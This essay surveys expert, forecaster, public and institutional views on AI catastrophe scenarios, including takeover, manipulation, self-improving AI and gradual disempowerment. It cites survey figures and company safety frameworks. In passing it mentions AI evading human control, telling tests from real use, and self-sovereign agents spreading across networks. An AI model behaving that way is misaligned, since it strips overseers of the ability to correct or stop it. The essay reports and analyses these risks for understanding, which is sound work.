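The items about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. The second experiment gave the critics some support, because people thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. It didn't recur in the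 third and largest experiment, in which people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

The results are fairly strong evidence that a few headlines don't make people forget about bias or lost jobs, but they don't show what years of headlines would do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they also can't show what happens in institutions, because a minister has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget, even if both care about all the problems. The British government's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park concentrated on the most capable models, and critics saw this focus as a distraction. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, covers both hiring software and the most powerful general-purpose models.

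*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) adds that ChatGPT could have caused both the investment in AI and the warnings about it, so their growing together doesn't show that the warnings attracted the money. To test whether the warnings distract institutions, researchers could compare how legislators divided their hearings and how funders divided their grants before and after the warnings became prominent in 2023.

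## Which scenarios do researchers and institutions take seriously?

Researchers, governments and AI companies take three of the scenarios seriously: an AI takeover, manipulation by AI, and a runaway in AI research. Researchers also discuss gradual disempowerment, but company safety tests almost never cover it. The main surveys, official reports and company tests don't cover uploading.

A scenario can be taken seriously in at least four senses: experts think it fairly probable, an official risk report discusses it, companies test their models for it, or people earn a living by studying it. It can be taken seriously in some of these senses without much evidence that it will happen. Astronomers, for example, earn salaries for tracking asteroids that almost certainly won't hit the Earth this century, because a large one would do terrible damage.

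### Surveys of AI researchers

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. This matches a poll by the technology news site Cybernews. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* covers that poll in more detail. Between 1 and 9 October, Cybernews surveyed 103 people online who had written or contributed to AI papers, including preprints. Of these, 39.2% wanted to slow development, 15.7% wanted to suspend it temporarily, and 25.5% wanted to keep the present pace.

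In total, 54.9% favored slowing or stopping. But even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of nearly ten points, so the true share could be below half. This sample wasn't random, because people chose whether to answer the online poll, and nobody can quantify the error that adds.

Almost half of the respondents expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, although Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. One person could give both answers, since someone who expects a good outcome can still see a 10% chance of a catastrophe.

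AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run a much larger survey four times, inviting researchers who have published at the leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 participants in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The answers to the fourth survey date from December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

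The most quoted survey question asks for the probability that future AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers in 2023. In the 2024 survey, the median was 10% and the mean was 18%, from 1,489 answers.

The median doubled but the mean hardly moved, so opinion may have shifted much less than the median did. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 1%, 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few researchers change their minds.

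Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said on the American television program *The AI Regulation Debate* (TVW, 2026) that the median researcher saw about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". That overstates the result, because the survey question also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose power, and nobody knows how respondents divided their estimates between the two outcomes. The question also doesn't specify how the loss would happen, so a researcher who feared only a slow decline could give the same number as one who feared an attack.

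### Who answers, and what they think the question means

Only about a tenth of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted for the fourth survey responded. Half of those who answered the extinction question put the probability at 10% or more. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up a third of all the researchers contacted, and if they were three times as likely, a quarter. The survey's title mentions progress in AI rather than danger, which should limit this bias, but nobody knows by how much.

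Self-selection can be far stronger than that. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey of people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, their median answer to a version of the extinction question was in the 40% to 60% band, roughly ten times the researchers' median in 2023.

Critics also distrust AI Impacts, the organization that runs the survey. It has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has backed campaigns about extinction from AI. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some researchers suggest that this influenced how AI Impacts framed its questions, and the computer scientist Tim van Erven calls such vague ideas a smokescreen for more urgent problems. Grace replies that there should be at least one survey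 on whether researchers worry about extinction. That is worth knowing, but her reply doesn't address the wording of the questions.

AI Impacts has partly tested whether the wording affects the answers. In 2023 it asked the question in four ways, and its *FAQ* reports a median of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. AI Impacts concludes that the finding is robust. However, the version with the 10% median asked specifically about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, which can't be more likely than AI causing those outcomes in any way. Different researchers answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but naming a cause seems to have made researchers consider the outcome more likely.

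The wording of a question affects estimates of timing even more. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Other respondents answered a similar question about when machines could fully take over every occupation. DailyAI gives their answer as 2116, which is 69 years later, so neither date on its own represents the expert view.

When a group of British social scientists asked AI researchers an open question about what worried them most, only 3% named a threat to human existence from out-of-control AI, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. The most common answers included malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Responsible AI UK presents this as a correction to media hype. The result shows that extinction isn't most researchers' main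 worry, but it doesn't contradict AI Impacts' findings, because someone can think extinction is 10% likely and still worry more about a harm that is already happening.

Statements by famous individuals add little to the surveys. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) also quotes him as saying that nobody knows how to estimate it. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading AI laboratories. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Smartmania notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

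### Forecasters are less worried than experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict rare events, compares AI experts with *superforecasters*, people who have done unusually well in forecasting competitions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a round of questions about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article gives the median answers from late spring 2026.

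| Catastrophe caused by AI by | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 2% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 5% | 2.4% |

These figures can't be compared directly with AI Impacts' 10%, because the institute's question excludes gradual disempowerment and any takeover that kills few people, but could include a pandemic or a nuclear war that AI caused without seizing power. The participants mentioned engineered diseases, autonomous weapons and nuclear escalation as well as an uncontrollable AI. One of the less worried participants thought that deaths on this scale would probably involve human decisions, even if AI played a supporting role.

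In at least one respect, superforecasters expect faster AI progress than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster predicted that by 2028 an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, while the median expert said 2030. Slower expected progress therefore doesn't explain the gap, so superforecasters must be less worried about what capable AI would do, or more confident that people would deal with it.

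The institute had already tried to find the source of such disagreements by having 22 people debate them. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the concerned group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the skeptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. But when the question covered a thousand years and also counted very low well-being and large falls in population, the skeptics' median rose to 30% and the concerned group's to 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon a disaster could happen and how severe it would be.

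Neither group has earned much trust on this question. Superforecasters have a record of success, but mostly on events that were a few months or years away and resembled earlier ones. Experts know the technology better, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that they have no track record in predicting AGI. They also disagree about milestones that are much easier to define than a catastrophe. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, so if the proof that Claude helped produce holds up, the second group was too cautious about mathematics.

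In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, a quarter of researchers put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes that the field can't agree on anything, so outsiders have no consensus to rely on. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a similar split among 50 Nordic researchers. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the probability of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 at 60% to 80%, others thought the evidence was very weak, and some said nobody knows enough to give a number.

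Readers of Hanania's article made two good replies. One wrote that governments should try to greatly reduce the risk of extinction whether it is 2% or 17%, so the policy would be much the same. Another suggested that some low forecasts already assume that governments will restrict the technology. A government that relaxed because of such a forecast would undermine the assumption behind it.

### How researchers rank the scenarios

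The 2023 AI Impacts survey is more useful for comparing the scenarios than for estimating the chance of extinction. Researchers rated how much concern, from none to extreme, each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that these five ranked highest.

| Scenario | Share who thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern |
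|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as faked videos | 86% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

People do most of the harm in these five scenarios. The survey's closest equivalent to a takeover, in which a powerful AI causes a catastrophe because its goals are wrong, ranked below all five. So did its closest equivalent to gradual disempowerment, in which automation leaves most people economically powerless. None of the survey's eleven scenarios involved uploading. Still, AI Impacts stresses that at least a third of researchers thought each of the eleven deserved substantial or extreme concern.

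The ranking mixes likelihood with severity because "concern" covers both. Researchers had already seen faked videos, which were common in 2023. They had not seen an AI catastrophe, so anyone who rated that scenario as extremely concerning was probably thinking of how bad it would be.

The order was similar three years later, after the summer's break-ins. In the Cybernews poll, 37.9% of researchers said misuse by people was the greatest AI risk of the next ten years. Another 28.2% chose structural effects, such as concentrated power and weakened institutions, and 20.4% chose misaligned AI. Each respondent could pick only one, so the results don't show how many people feared all of them. The gap between structural effects and misalignment is about eight people, too few to say which worries researchers more.

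*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, from 2021, found considerable disagreement among specialists in AI risk about which of five routes to disaster was most likely. The five included deliberate misuse of AI and a war made possible by AI.

Researchers have become much more willing to believe in self-improving AI. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, published in 2017, they rated the argument that once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. 29% thought the argument was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% put the chances at about even, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. In October 2026, 26.2% of respondents to Cybernews' survey said that AI could already improve itself with little human involvement, and another 21.4% expected this within two years. The two questions differ, since a system could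 help build its successor without making technological progress ten times as fast.

### What the public thinks

The American public is worried too, though not only about machines taking over. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many wanted the government to protect workers.

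A year earlier, YouGov had asked 1,770 American adults the extinction question. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Among chatbot users in the same sample, 85% found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. Their fear could still be sincere, because one person gains nothing by giving up a chatbot if the danger comes from what a company is building. Respondents could also have meant anything from 10% to 60% by "somewhat likely". The polls are good evidence that people want more control over AI, but they don't help determine which scenario is likely.

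### The international report

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to an official account of these dangers. Its second edition, published in February 2026, sorts them into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole.

The panel classes loss of control as a malfunction and defines it as situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. It concluded that current systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving at some of them, such as working unaided for long periods and telling a test from real use. It also noted that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. The panel wrote this five months before the attack on Hugging Face, though even that attack fell far short of its definition.

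Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, is blunter when he speaks for himself. He told Canada's House of Commons in March that dangerous models that could evade human control were "on the horizon", according to International Business Times. A panel of experts from many countries has to find wording most of them accept, so its report will usually be milder than what its most worried members would say on their own.

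The panel treats manipulation mainly as something people do with AI. It accepts that in experiments AI can change people's beliefs about as well as human writers can, and says that people have used it this way in the real world, but not widely. It doesn't describe an AI that secretly runs society. Yann LeCun, who thinks fears of a takeover are overblown, is more worried than the panel about who owns the systems. He told TVW's program that "capture and centralized control of AI" was the biggest danger, because people will get nearly all their information through AI.

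The second edition covers parts of gradual disempowerment in its chapters on jobs and human autonomy, though it has no chapter under that name. The autonomy chapter discusses weakened critical thinking and excessive trust in machines. The first edition, in January 2025, came closer to describing gradual disempowerment by distinguishing active loss of control, in which AI undermines human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising that oversight. The second edition also mentions AI that speeds up AI research as one way progress could accelerate before 2030, but it doesn't discuss uploading.

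### What companies test for

The leading companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards each ability triggers. The table compares the lists in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, Anthropic's February 2026 policy and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Formal threshold | Formal threshold | Formal threshold |
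| Hacking | Formal threshold | Tests, without a formal threshold | Formal threshold |
| AI that automates AI research | Formal threshold | Formal threshold | Formal threshold |
| Misaligned AI that evades control | Subject of research | Formal threshold | Exploratory threshold |
| Large-scale manipulation | Dropped in April 2025 | None | Formal threshold |
| Gradual disempowerment | None | None | None |
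| Uploading | None | None | None |

OpenAI included persuasion in its first framework, in 2023. When it dropped the category, it said it would address the problem through its usage rules, such as restrictions on political campaigning. Five months later, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own list. Both companies could read the same experiments, so they seem to have disagreed less about the evidence than about who should handle the problem.

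These lists favor dangers that a company can test in one model within a few weeks. An engineer can test whether a model can break into a practice network, but not whether people will still have any influence over their governments after 15 years of using the model. Gradual disempowerment would probably be missing from the lists even if everyone at the companies thought it was the most likely scenario.

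Some company staff worry about outcomes beyond the lists. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote a personal essay in September about "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him calling a genuine loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act". His essay does not commit OpenAI to anything.

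American security officials have similar worries. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 current and former officials, military officers and other specialists in *AI and the Future of National Security*. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% of them thought the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI had reached the most they would accept while continuing to push for American leadership in the technology. The survey closed before the public knew about the summer's break-ins.

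### Who studies what

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed 272 specialists in three anonymous rounds in late 2025, gives a rough count of the people who study each danger. Specialists could name several areas of expertise, and 127 named the loss of human agency and autonomy, while 125 named AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. So gradual disempowerment, or something near it, has about as many experts as takeover does. But "human agency" also covers milder subjects, such as whether people trust a machine's recommendation too readily. Almost all of the specialists had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company. Their answers are therefore a good guide to what specialists study, but don't reliably show how worried the whole field is.

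They agreed that users and the general public are the most exposed to the risks, while developers and governments have most of the responsibility for dealing with them, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

Most of the few people who work on brain emulation are trying to make it work rather than warning against it.

### The scenarios compared

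| Scenario | Experts' views | International report, 2026 | Company tests | People who study it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | 29% thought the argument likely to be right in 2016; 26% said in 2026 that AI could already improve itself | A possible cause of faster progress | All three companies | Company staff, METR and some economists |
| AI takeover | Median of 10% for extinction or severe disempowerment by any route | Chapter on loss of control | Two companies have thresholds, and OpenAI does research | 125 of the 272 specialists |
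| Hidden control | 79% seriously concerned about mass manipulation; no estimate for secret control | Chapter on manipulation | Google DeepMind only | Persuasion researchers, and a few people working on secret loyalties |
| Gradual disempowerment | 28% call structural effects the greatest risk; no separate estimate | Parts of the chapters on jobs and autonomy | None | Up to 127 of the 272 specialists |
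| Absorption into computers | Not among AI Impacts' scenarios | Absent | None | Fewer than 500, mostly builders |

Researchers and institutions take the intelligence explosion seriously mostly because of evidence that AI does a growing share of AI research, though nobody has shown that this cycle of AI improving AI can sustain itself.

Manipulation also ranks high because of evidence, but that evidence shows shifts of opinion that mostly fade, a much milder effect than the one people fear. The 79% of researchers who say that mass manipulation deserves serious concern may well be thinking of propaganda, so their answer doesn't support the idea of an AI that quietly governs everyone.

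Takeover ranks high mainly because of its severity, and it would do so even if the least worried forecasters were right. A tenth of the world's population is more than 800 million people, so a 0.1% chance of losing that many by 2030 means an average of more than 800,000 deaths. About as many people die on the world's roads in eight months, and governments spend heavily on road safety. The 0.1% covers every kind of AI catastrophe, so the figure for takeover alone would be lower. The break-ins of 2026 are evidence only for the early steps of a takeover.

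Gradual disempowerment is the hardest scenario to rank by how seriously experts take it, because nobody has asked a large sample of them how likely it is. Company tests can't detect it, so its absence from them doesn't show that it won't happen.

Uploading ranks last for lack of evidence, although the outcome could be as bad as any of the others.
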